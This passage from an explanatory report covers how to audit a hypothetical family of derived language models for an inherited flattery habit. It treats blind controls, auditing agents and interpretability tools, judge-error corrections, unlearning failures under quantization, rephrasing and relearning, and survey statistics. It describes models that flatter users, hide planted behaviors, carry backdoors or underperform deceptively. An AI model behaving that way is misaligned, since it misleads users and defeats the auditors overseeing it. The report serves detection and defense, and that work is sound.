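Sensitivity also depends on the behavior being tested for. Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor investigate 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, sex or age. All of the models showed their bias often enough to qualify, but the auditor identified racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. It did best with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Alder's auditor therefore can't use a sensitivity figure from a test for a different behavior.

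### Controls that are too easy

Planted behaviors are often easier to find than real ones because researchers train them in with thousands of examples on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how much this can inflate a test's results. It compared the internal activity of 33 such models on unrelated web text with that of the same models before the planting. The difference alone often revealed the subject. An AI investigator that could see this difference identified the broad aim of the training in 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for one that could only send prompts.

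The researchers then mixed the planted material with an equal amount of unrelated text. The investigator's average grade no longer rose above the level for naming the broad subject, whichever version they tried. A developer who had measured sensitivity only on models trained without the unrelated text would have badly overestimated how well the test works on a model with broader training.

The investigator's success rate also depends on the type of training data. In *AuditBench*, some models learned their behavior from documents describing it and others from example conversations. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of cases with the easiest combination of training methods and in 22.2 percent with the hardest.

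Alder picked up flattery during broad training, so its controls should learn it from flattering answers scattered through a large ordinary dataset. Even this training can leave stylistic clues. Wang and colleagues found that adding general chat data made bullet lists appear in 11.1 percent of one group's written reasoning, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model. If the clean models get the same chat data, testers can't use the style to pick out the controls.

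### Looking at outputs and looking inside

The methods in these studies need different kinds of access and make different mistakes.

| Method | What it needs | What it found | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The ability to send messages | 35.5 percent of planted behaviors (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Missed many that depend on context |
| Many varied prompts written by a helper model | Control over how the conversation or reply begins | 51.6 to 58.0 percent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Helped little with the hardest models |
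| Probe, which looks for a known pattern of internal activity | The weights, and examples of the pattern | Signs of deception in an underperforming model (Taylor and colleagues) | Harmless habits set it off |
| Comparison of internal activity with the base model | Both models' weights | The broad aim of 91 percent of narrowly trained models | Failed when the training data were diluted |
| Comparison of next-token scores with the base model | Both models' scores and a shared vocabulary | Words related to about a third of planted biases (Kocher and colleagues) | Gave clues that someone still had to interpret |
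| Activation oracle, a model that describes another's internal activity in words | The weights and a trained oracle | A bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 investigations, compared with 1 of 16 by chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Didn't help with every behavior |

Comparing next-token scores is fairly simple. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the same ordinary text, subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's, and counts which tokens gain most often. A model trained on cake recipes, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. This method worked better than comparing internal activity when the training data was diluted, and text in many languages revealed behaviors that English text missed.

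Varied prompts worked best in *AuditBench*, even though internal tools provide more information than conversation. On the models trained hardest not to confess, internal tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. *AuditBench* reports that an investigator could waste time on misleading clues, or see a good clue and fail to work out what it meant.

For Alder, internal methods are most useful for suggesting what to ask next. The developer has a copy from before the flattery appeared, which makes comparisons easier than for an outsider. But Sprig has a different internal layout, so the auditor can't compare its activity directly with that copy's. If an internal test gives a strong signal but no prompt brings out the behavior, the auditor should record the model as unresolved, because a suppressed behavior would give the same result.

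### Errors by the automated judge

With thousands of answers per model, the auditor needs another language model to do most of the grading. This judge will miss some flattering answers and flag some honest ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (judge's sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

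False alarms matter most when the behavior is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of bad answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones. If only 0.1 percent of answers are bad, the judge will flag about 2.1 percent of all answers, and almost all of those flags will be false alarms.

The correction requires people to grade a sample of the same answers so that the auditor knows both error rates. It becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ratings.

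A judge that reports no defects causes a different problem, because no formula can recover the true rate from a count of zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them.

The judge's notes did record many of the chatbot's errors, including 114 problems with confirming orders or keeping track of the cart in a set of 220 conversations. The scoring form had no category for these problems, so the judge put 113 of them under "brand voice", which did not count toward the pass-or-fail verdict. Alder's scoring form should therefore have a separate entry for each kind of flattery in the definition, including failing to mention a flaw, and every entry should count toward the verdict.

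The rule of three also gives a weaker limit when the judge misses bad answers. If the judge catches only a fraction s of them, a clean result from n prompts puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/(n × s). A judge that catches half of the bad answers would raise Alder-Med's limit from 1 percent to 2 percent.

Evaluators should check the judge separately in each context. Vo and colleagues used a simple search for the word "owl" as their judge, and had a person review 340 answers without seeing the search results. The two agreed every time, which puts an upper bound of 2.8 percent on the share of owls the search missed overall. But only 15 of the answers came from tests with an empty system prompt, where the upper bound is 20.4 percent.

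Positive results need checking too. In another batch of Zhang's conversations, reviewers reported 147 suspected problems. A second reviewer tried to refute each one and could not refute 85 of them. Alder's auditor could confirm a positive result by sending new messages in the same context to both the suspect model and its never-trained control, then having people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

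### A protocol for one model

A test of Alder-Law could go as follows:

1. Before testing, write down the contexts, the number of messages and the results that would count as a pass.
2. Have a colleague prepare 60 positive controls and 60 clean models, and mix them with the real models under neutral names.
3. Send each model at least 1,000 different messages per context, and send the same messages to its never-trained control.
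4. For rare and dangerous forms of flattery, send 3,000 different messages, which would limit the rate to about 0.1 percent if none succeeds.
5. Spend a fixed amount of time trying to draw out the behavior with varied prompts and comparisons with the base model.
6. Have people grade a random sample from every context, including answers that the judge passed.
7. Repeat every positive result with new messages.
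8. If anyone can download the weights, add a relearning test.

The auditor should publish the counts as well as the percentages. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined how AI developers report such results, notes that readers can't interpret a rate of 0 percent without knowing how many trials there were and how the developer chose them.

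Suppose that the testers get these results on the 120 prepared models:

| Prepared models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on data that included flattering answers | 15 of 15 |
| Distilled from Alder | 13 of 15 |
| Merged with a clean model to weaken the habit | 12 of 15 |
| Trained to flatter in only one context | 8 of 15 |
| All positive controls | 48 of 60 |
| Clean models | 3 of 60 |

The test's sensitivity is 48/60, or 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 68 to 88 percent. Even if the testers had found all 60, the rule of three would show only that sensitivity was above about 95 percent.

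The test's sensitivity of 80 percent applies to a family with the same mix of affected models as the controls. The test found 53 percent of the affected controls that flatter in only one context and 89 percent of the others. If half of Alder's affected descendants flattered in only one context, the test's sensitivity would be about 71 percent. The auditor should therefore publish the sensitivity for each group and use 68 percent, the lower end of the interval, as a cautious overall estimate.

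## What machine unlearning tests show, and how they have failed

The protocol for Alder-Law ended with a relearning test, which takes far more work than sending messages. The test was included because, in machine unlearning research, models have often passed the standard tests and then produced the supposedly forgotten material after a small change. These failures are easier to interpret than most audit results, because the researchers chose what the model had to forget and could sometimes train a control model that never learned it.

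Machine unlearning succeeds if the resulting model matches one retrained without the unwanted data. Retraining a large language model is very expensive, so researchers instead adjust the existing weights to try to produce an equivalent model.

### What certified unlearning proves

A few methods come with a mathematical guarantee that they succeed. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, give the usual definition. It compares the models that unlearning could produce with those that retraining could produce. Let T be any set of models, such as all those that flatter in more than 15 percent of answers. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every T,

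Pr(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. A small ε means that the two kinds of model are hard to tell apart, and δ allows for a small extra probability.

Suppose retraining Alder without its flattering examples would produce a model in T 1 percent of the time, and δ is 0.00001. With ε = 0.1, unlearning would produce a model in T at most 1.1 percent of the time. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.7 percent. With ε = 5, it is above 100 percent, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often unlearning produces such a model.

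Because T can be any set, a certificate with a small ε covers even tests that nobody has invented yet. It also covers later changes to the model, because quantizing or fine-tuning the certified model and a retrained model in the same way leaves them about as hard to tell apart as before. A certified Alder-Fixed would therefore pass a relearning test.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover Alder-Law, which still contains the uncorrected weights, or a model that merges Alder-Law with the certified one. The retraining standard would require retraining every affected descendant separately, in order of inheritance. *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (2024) uses this procedure as its baseline for families of image classifiers.

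The bigger obstacle is getting a certificate for a language model at all. One common method first moves the weights close to where retraining would have put them and then hides the remaining difference under random noise. If the distance between the two sets of weights is at most Δ, Guo and Cao's formula requires noise on every weight with a standard deviation of at least

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

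With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8Δ. But noise of this size is added to each weight separately, while Δ is the distance across all the weights together. In a model with 7 billion weights, the combined noise would be about 4.8 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 400,000 times as large as the difference it is meant to hide. Unless Δ is extremely small, the noise will ruin the model.

The developer also has to put a limit on Δ without retraining. Many proofs do this by assuming that the training error is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's error has a much more complicated shape. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid the assumption by limiting the size of the weights or updates and adding noise while fine-tuning on the remaining data. Their main tests used networks with about 4,000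 and 20,000 weights, and they name scaling to very large models as a limitation. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) leaves open whether the conditions for extending its proof hold for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Another common assumption is that the deleted data are a random sample. Alder's flattering examples would all be of one kind. Guo and Cao show that such deletions loosen the bound on Δ and require the developer to add more noise.

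When an assumption fails, a certificate can be worthless without anyone noticing. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested for this by repeatedly training a model on a random half of some candidate data, applying an unlearning method to remove that half, and trying to guess from the finished model which half it had seen. The better their guesses, the larger ε must be. One method, whose proof requires convexity, had an ε of at least 142.5 on an image classifier, which was worse than any result they got from methods with no proof.

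Two methods whose assumptions held did much better. But for one of them, the audit gave a value near zero even at settings where the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000. A good result in this audit is therefore weak evidence that ε is small.

### How the benchmarks keep score

Since certificates are out of reach for most language models, researchers usually rely on benchmarks. Three of them appear in most recent work.

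| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How it measures forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each | Word overlap with the right answer, the probability of that answer, and similarity to a model trained without those authors |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions; with four options, guessing gives 25 percent |
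| MUSE | The Harry Potter books, or 889 BBC news articles | Whether the model can reproduce passages word for word or answer questions about them |

All three also check that the model keeps its other abilities. Because TOFU's authors are invented, a retrained control is fairly easy to build. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that a model retrained without two of the invented authors still had a surprisingly high score for word overlap on questions about them, 0.414 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plausible wrong answer probably shares many words with the right one, so a score of zero would be a sign of something other than forgetting.

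*A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) found such a sign in a model's internal activity. Before unlearning, the activity was similar for the text to be forgotten and text the model had never seen. Afterward, the activity for the forgotten text was very different from that for both the never-seen text and the text the model was supposed to keep. The model had apparently learned to recognize the forgotten text and respond to it differently.

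### Asking in a different way

The benchmarks mostly ask direct questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tried less direct questions on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They used four unlearning methods to remove 40 answers about two of TOFU's authors. The resulting models scored between 0.765 and 0.999 out of 1 for similarity to a model never trained on those authors.

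The researchers then had another model rewrite each question in eight styles, including role-play and false claims of authority. The unlearned models now revealed at least part of the answer in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of cases, compared with 87.5 percent for the model before unlearning. Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95 percent of cases, although by a different measure.

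The high figures probably overstate how much the models remembered. An automated judge counted any response that scored above 0.2 out of 1 as a leak, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts agreed with only seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. Some right answers are also easy to guess. The paper's showcase example is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City. Testing a model that was never trained on the material would have shown how often guessing succeeds, but the researchers don't report such a control for this test.

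*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for revealing questions. One model rewrites a question, a judge scores how much the answer gives away, and the first model builds on the versions that scored best. The search can try up to 4,220 versions of each question. On 400 TOFU questions, ordinary prompts recovered between 0 and 4.75 percent of the answers from seven unlearned models, while the search recovered between 8.25 and 60 percent.

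This method has a weakness, because the model that rewrites the questions has access to the right answers and its rewordings might contain hints. Multiple-choice questions make the results even harder to interpret. The search succeeded on 93 of 100 WMDP questions for one unlearned model, but among thousands of rewordings, one will often lead even a model without the knowledge to pick the right option. A search this long also needs to be run on a control model that was never trained on the material being tested.

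### Asking again

Testers can sometimes recover more of the answers a model was meant to unlearn just by sampling more replies to each question. From a model treated with one unlearning method, Rybak and colleagues recovered 2 percent of the TOFU answers with ordinary questions. When they sampled ten replies per question, without adapting the prompt to earlier replies, they recovered 18.5 percent. They recovered 34.5 percent with 100 replies and 45.25 percent with 1,000. Other methods held up much better, and for two of them 1,000 replies per question recovered only 1.75 percent.

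If a model reveals the answer in one reply out of 1,000 on average, a tester who samples one reply will almost certainly see nothing, while a tester who samples 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of seeing the answer at least once. A popular chatbot gives far more replies than that every day. For Alder-Med, the auditor should therefore repeat the most dangerous prompts many times, as well as sending many different ones.

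### Why rounding can undo unlearning

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantization can also restore forgotten knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls this one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it requires no further training or special prompts. Someone who compresses a model this way to fit it on a laptop can restore the knowledge by accident.

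Quantization can undo unlearning by rounding away small changes to the weights. For example, suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, and quantization then rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the quantized weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

*QUAIL* (2026) reports that changes smaller than half a rounding step disappear in this way, and that quantization brought back more than 80 percent of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. The half-step rule is exact only for a weight in the middle of its rounding interval. A tiny change can push a weight near the edge into the next interval, which moves its rounded value by a full step. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, a change of a tenth of a step will vanish in 90 percent of them and become ten times too large in the rest. Unlearning that relied on many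 small, coordinated changes may not survive quantization.

Whether a change survives rounding depends heavily on the number of bits. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow only 16, so over the same range a 4-bit step is 17 times as wide as an 8-bit step. A change of a tenth of a 4-bit step is therefore 1.7 steps at eight bits, which is large enough to survive.

This suggests making larger changes to fewer weights, and several newer methods do something similar. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a large improvement from perturbing only about 0.1 percent of the weights. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at eight-bit or four-bit precision, although individual scores fluctuated.

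*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reported more mixed results. After 4-bit rounding, its model's score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose by 9.43 points to 28.80, while its score on the forgotten books fell by 5.42 points to 25.48. A method that survives rounding on one kind of material may not survive it on another.

If the developer made Alder-Fixed by slightly changing many of Alder's weights, a 4-bit copy of Alder-Fixed could flatter almost as much as Alder.

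### Relearning after brief training

A little fine-tuning often brings back forgotten knowledge, but it is hard to show that the model recovered the knowledge rather than learned it from the new examples. Deeb and Roger proposed a way to do this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). The tester fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten facts and then asks about others. Since the training examples don't contain those other facts, accuracy above chance must come from something still in the weights.

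Later experiments confirmed that fast recovery is common. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments with different methods. Almost all made the model perform badly on the target material, but relearning typically restored its performance immediately. The researchers got better results by repeatedly training a copy of the model to regain the ability and using that copy to choose which weights to change. They suspect that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant parts of the network dormant, so that further unlearning can no longer target them.

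How much forgotten knowledge returns with further training depends heavily on the training examples. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few forgotten or closely related examples fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that harmless data could also restore it, so researchers may disagree about which examples count as unrelated. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) got the strongest recovery from a mixture of forgotten and retained examples. With enough training, the knowledge returned for every unlearning method it tested, so the important measure is how quickly it returns.

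In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that matters most for certification. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and trained a control model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's predictions in both languages until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean about as well as any model could.

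The researchers next trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The bilingual model improved much faster than the control, so it must have kept something useful from its earlier training. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the control. It learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. They found the same pattern in models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

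Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers while one of them is much closer to regaining the lost ability. An auditor who only sent messages could not have told them apart, however many they sent.

### Measuring relearning against a control

This is why the best available test of removal is to compare how fast a model relearns with how fast a never-trained control learns. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison on the TOFU benchmark. Its method slowed relearning more than older methods did, but less than retraining without the data.

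For Alder, the tester would train Alder-Fixed and its control on the same flattering answers in the same order, stopping at intervals to measure how often each model flatters. The numbers below are invented examples of what the tester might see.

| Flattering examples so far | Never-trained control | Alder-Fixed, if the habit is only suppressed | Alder-Fixed, if the habit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
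| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| 100 | 35% | 61% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 71% | 70% |

A tester who measured only at the start or after 1,000 examples would see no difference between the models. The training budget has to fall in the range where a difference could appear, and nobody knows that range in advance. The learning rate also matters, so Lee and colleagues tried several and used the fastest recovery at each point. This is sensible because someone trying to restore the habit would also look for a setting that works.

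The test can be difficult when the habit is easy to teach. Vo and colleagues needed only 90 examples to give a model a preference for owls, and flattery may be just as easy to teach. If the control learns to flatter after 30 examples, any difference between suppression and removal will show up within those 30. The tester would have to measure after every few examples and repeat the test with several random selections of examples to separate a real difference from luck.

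Choosing a control is hard because it should resemble the cleaned model in everything except the habit. The two models may not even show the habit at the same rate at the start. The models that He and colleagues cleaned, for example, cheated far less often than models never trained to cheat. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that the size of the recovery is hard to interpret when starting points differ, so it saves each model at many stages of unlearning and compares versions that start with nearly the same accuracy.

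The right control may not exist for descendants. Building one for Alder-Law requires its legal training text, which its maker might be unwilling to share. The auditor could use similar legal documents instead, but should then report the result as less certain.

A damaged model can also give a misleading result. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that could hardly answer anything because unlearning had damaged it. Fine-tuning partly restored its general abilities, which raised its score on the forgotten material. The tester should therefore track unrelated abilities during relearning, and treat a simultaneous rise in all scores as general repair.

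A model that passes a relearning test still needs the other tests. Rybak and colleagues found that relearning results only weakly predicted how much a model would reveal under adversarial questions. Relearning tests measure how easily someone could change the weights back, while adversarial questions test the model as it is, and users are exposed to both risks.

### Methods that have done better

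The third model in the Korean experiment suggests a remedy. A student with random starting weights learns only from its teacher's outputs, so if the teacher never shows a behavior, the student has little to learn it from. Lee and colleagues tested this by suppressing an ability with each of three ordinary unlearning methods, then distilling each suppressed model into a fresh student. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

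Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the teacher to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and when both are 1, it starts from random weights. The researchers then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as that retraining. It needed labels for 0.01 percent of the training data.

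The results depend on how well the teacher suppresses the behavior. In the arithmetic experiment, one teacher still solved 6.8 percent of the forbidden problems and had lost much of its skill at the permitted ones. Its student resisted relearning less well than the student of a teacher that solved only 1.3 percent. If Alder-Fixed still flatters in a context the developer never checked, its student could learn to flatter there too. A damaged copy also keeps some of its teacher's weights, and the owl experiments showed that hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a starting point. The auditor should test such a student like any other derived model.

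The other promising approach is to keep the unwanted material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two key terms. In one version, a small language model then judged which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version removed them all, which was about 8 to 9 percent of the data. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

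The resulting models had 6.9 billion weights and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Other safeguards for open models usually fail within a few hundred steps, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

The researchers' own experiments also exposed two weaknesses. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. And when the researchers combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt, they defeated every defense they tested, including filtering together with a second safeguard. The test also stopped at 10,000 steps, and an attacker could keep training beyond that.

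Neither approach repairs the models already in circulation. Filtering requires training a new Alder from scratch, and distillation produces a new student but leaves Alder-Law and its descendants unchanged. Both would be more useful for creating a clean starting point for a replacement family.

### From forgetting facts to losing a habit

Most of these experiments concern facts and skills, so it is unclear how well their results apply to flattery. The rounding problem should apply fully, because it depends on the size of the changes to the weights and not on what the weights encode. The main result of the Korean experiment probably applies too, because training changes outputs first and need not remove whatever produced the old ones.

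A single bad answer is weaker evidence of a habit than of retained knowledge. If a model correctly names an invented author's parents and their unusual jobs, it almost certainly saw them in training. If it praises one bad business plan, it may just be doing what its never-trained control does in 10 percent of cases. Tests for a habit therefore have to measure rates. Adversarial prompts also need more care, because a prompt that pressures Alder to praise a plan can amount to a request for praise, which Alder should grant.

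It is also harder to delete the training data behind a habit than the data behind a fact. Certified unlearning starts from a list of the examples to remove, and O'Brien's filter relied on technical vocabulary. Alder learned to flatter during broad training, perhaps from thousands of answers that were each slightly too kind, and a search for key terms would not find them.

Backdoors are much closer to facts. A control model never trained on the backdoor will almost never give the same fixed reply to a meaningless trigger phrase, so one or two occurrences are strong evidence that the backdoor remains. Shankar and colleagues consider backdoors the hardest kind of association to remove by ordinary unlearning. They argue that suppression may be enough for copyrighted text, where the harm lies in reproducing it, but that backdoors and hazardous knowledge need to be truly forgotten.

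A tester could adapt Deeb and Roger's idea of training on one set and testing on another to check for a habit. The tester could train Alder-Fixed on flattering answers about business plans and then see whether it starts to flatter people about their poems. If the two sets contained unrelated facts, such a spread would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge. With flattery, the control might also start flattering people about their poems, so the tester should count only how much more Alder-Fixed does so than the control.

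## Reasoning from tested models to the whole family

The auditor now has a test that finds about 80 percent of the models with the habit. Suppose Alder's family has grown to 2,000 known models, and the auditor tests several hundred of them, chosen at random, and finds no cases. Some of the untested models could still have the habit, and so could some of the tested ones, because the test may have missed it. Veterinary scientists have a standard way to calculate, from a result like this, the probability that a whole population is free of an infection.

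### How many models to test

The calculation starts from the null hypothesis that the infection is present at or above the design prevalence. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, this lets the survey's designers set in advance the chance of the error they most want to avoid, declaring an infected population free of infection. With a design prevalence of 1 percent, the null hypothesis for Alder is that at least 20 of the 2,000 models have the habit.

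Let P be the design prevalence, Se the test sensitivity and n the number of models tested. A model drawn at random has the habit and fails the test with probability P × Se. The chance that all n models pass is (1 − P × Se)^n, so the chance of finding at least one case is

surveillance sensitivity = 1 − (1 − P × Se)^n

With P at 1 percent and Se at 0.8, each test has a 0.8 percent chance of finding a case, and the auditor needs 373 tests to reach a surveillance sensitivity of 95 percent. If 20 models had the habit and the auditor repeated the survey 20 times, about one of the surveys would miss all of those models.

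The formula treats the family as if it were endless. In a family of 2,000, each of the 20 affected models has an n/2,000 chance of being drawn and then a 0.8 chance of failing the test, so

surveillance sensitivity ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.8 × n/2,000)^20

and 348 tests are enough.

A weaker test requires a larger sample. By the first formula, the auditor would need 748 tests if Se were 0.4. At 0.68, the cautious estimate from the blind controls, it would need 440.

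An auditor with a fixed budget can start from the number of tests and calculate what prevalence they could rule out. If a hundred tests with a sensitivity of 0.8 all come back negative, the auditor can rule out a prevalence above 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, so up to about 74 of the 2,000 models could still have the habit.

A design prevalence of 1 percent is common, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) says it is not entirely clear why. EFSA's *Update of general guidelines for statistically sound and risk-based surveys* (2025) advises authorities to convert the percentage into a number before accepting it, since 1 percent of a million trees is 10,000 infested trees. It also describes a better-founded choice for *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that infects olive trees. In a simulated area with a million trees, an outbreak could still be eradicated at 4,000 infected trees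 even in the worst case, so a survey meant to catch outbreaks in time should use 0.4 percent or less.

Nobody has worked out a similar threshold for model families. The definition for Alder allowed 2 percent, which would now mean 40 models and require only 186 tests. Even with the stricter 1 percent used here, a survey could easily miss a few models. If only one model in the family had the habit, the 348-test survey would have about a 14 percent chance of finding it.

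### When a single affected model matters

For a dangerous behavior, such as endorsing a tenfold overdose, one affected model may be too many. Even if the auditor tested all 2,000 models, the chance of finding the one affected model would be only 80 percent, which is the test's sensitivity.

Testing every model a second time would raise the chance of catching an affected model from 80 to 96 percent (1 − 0.2²) if the second round's misses were independent of the first's. But a test with 80 percent sensitivity might have an 80 percent chance of catching any affected model on each attempt, or it might always catch the same four in five affected models and always miss the fifth. In the latter case, a second round would add nothing.

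Repeated audits suggest that unwanted behaviors are much easier to find in some models than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator on models with such behaviors. Using ordinary chat, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, ten more chat audits of that model would have less than a 50% chance of finding the bias.

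Medical researchers have the same problem with repeated screening. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following up with a different kind of test, since repeating the same one under the same conditions may not give an independent result. Even a different test may share some of the first one's misses. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people whom the first test passed. The combined sensitivity is therefore

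Se₁ + (1 − Se₁) × (sensitivity of the second test among the first one's misses)

The auditor can measure the last term by running the second test on the 12 of 60 positive controls that the first test missed. If it detects four of them, the two tests together have caught 52 of 60, or 87 percent. With only 12 controls, though, the second test's sensitivity among the misses could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. More controls of the kinds that the first test misses would narrow that range.

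A new method can also miss cases that the old one caught. When Sheshadri's investigator could also read a set of earlier test conversations, it found the concern for animals in only 37 of 64 audits. The auditor should therefore keep the first test when adding the second.

Using another company's language model as a second judge may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

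In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged whether the same claims were true. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. Reading the models' internal activity reduced that share from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, but only because this method was more accurate, and the errors were still at least as correlated as before. The experiments did not test judges of flattery, so the auditor would have to use the controls to measure how often both judges miss it. Human graders would be a safer second check.

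### Scenario trees

The basic formula assumes that every model is equally likely to have the habit and that the test works equally well on all of them. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a method for more complicated cases. Until then, officials could use a structured survey to calculate the probability that a population of animals was free of disease, but they had to weigh less structured evidence, such as routine reports from vets, by judgment. The method describes each source of evidence as a scenario tree, which follows a single animal through every step that leads to its infection being found or missed.

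Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, built such a tree for polio in Australia. The tree begins with the person's state, age and immunity, then gives the chance of infection at the design prevalence. The surveillance system detects an infected child only if the child becomes paralyzed, a doctor reports the case, someone collects two stool samples in time, and the laboratory finds the virus. At most about 2 percent of infections cause paralysis, and Australian doctors collected adequate samples in only 29 percent of reported cases.

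The researchers multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the paths that end in detection to get the chance of finding the virus through one person. They then used this to calculate the surveillance sensitivity for the whole country. With one person in 100,000 infected (about 199 people), the system had an 8.2 percent chance of detecting the virus in a given month. Meeting the World Health Organization's targets for reporting and sampling would have raised that to 23.8 percent.

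Suppose that in the tree for Alder's family, 200 models were fine-tuned directly from the original Alder, and each is ten times as likely to have the habit as any of the other 1,800. If x is the chance for each of those 1,800, then 1,800x + 200 × 10x = 20, so x is 0.526 percent.

```
One model drawn at random from the 2,000
├── higher-risk model (10%)
│   └── has the habit (5.26%)
│       ├── flatters widely (75%): test finds 89%
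│       └── flatters in one context (25%): test finds 53%
└── other model (90%)
    └── has the habit (0.526%)
        ├── flatters widely (75%): test finds 89%
        └── flatters in one context (25%): test finds 53%
```

The last step uses the results from the blind controls, a quarter of which flattered in only one context. The chance of finding a case is 0.42 percent for the two higher-risk paths combined and 0.38 percent for the other two. The total is 0.8 percent, the same as P × Se in the simple formula. The tree becomes useful when the auditor stops sampling at random, because it shows how much each part of the family contributes to that chance.

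### Testing the riskiest models first

An auditor who draws only from the 200 higher-risk models has a 4.2 percent chance of finding a case with each test, instead of 0.8 percent. Seventy tests are then enough for a surveillance sensitivity of 95 percent. This method, called risk-based sampling, reduces the number of tests needed here by about four-fifths.

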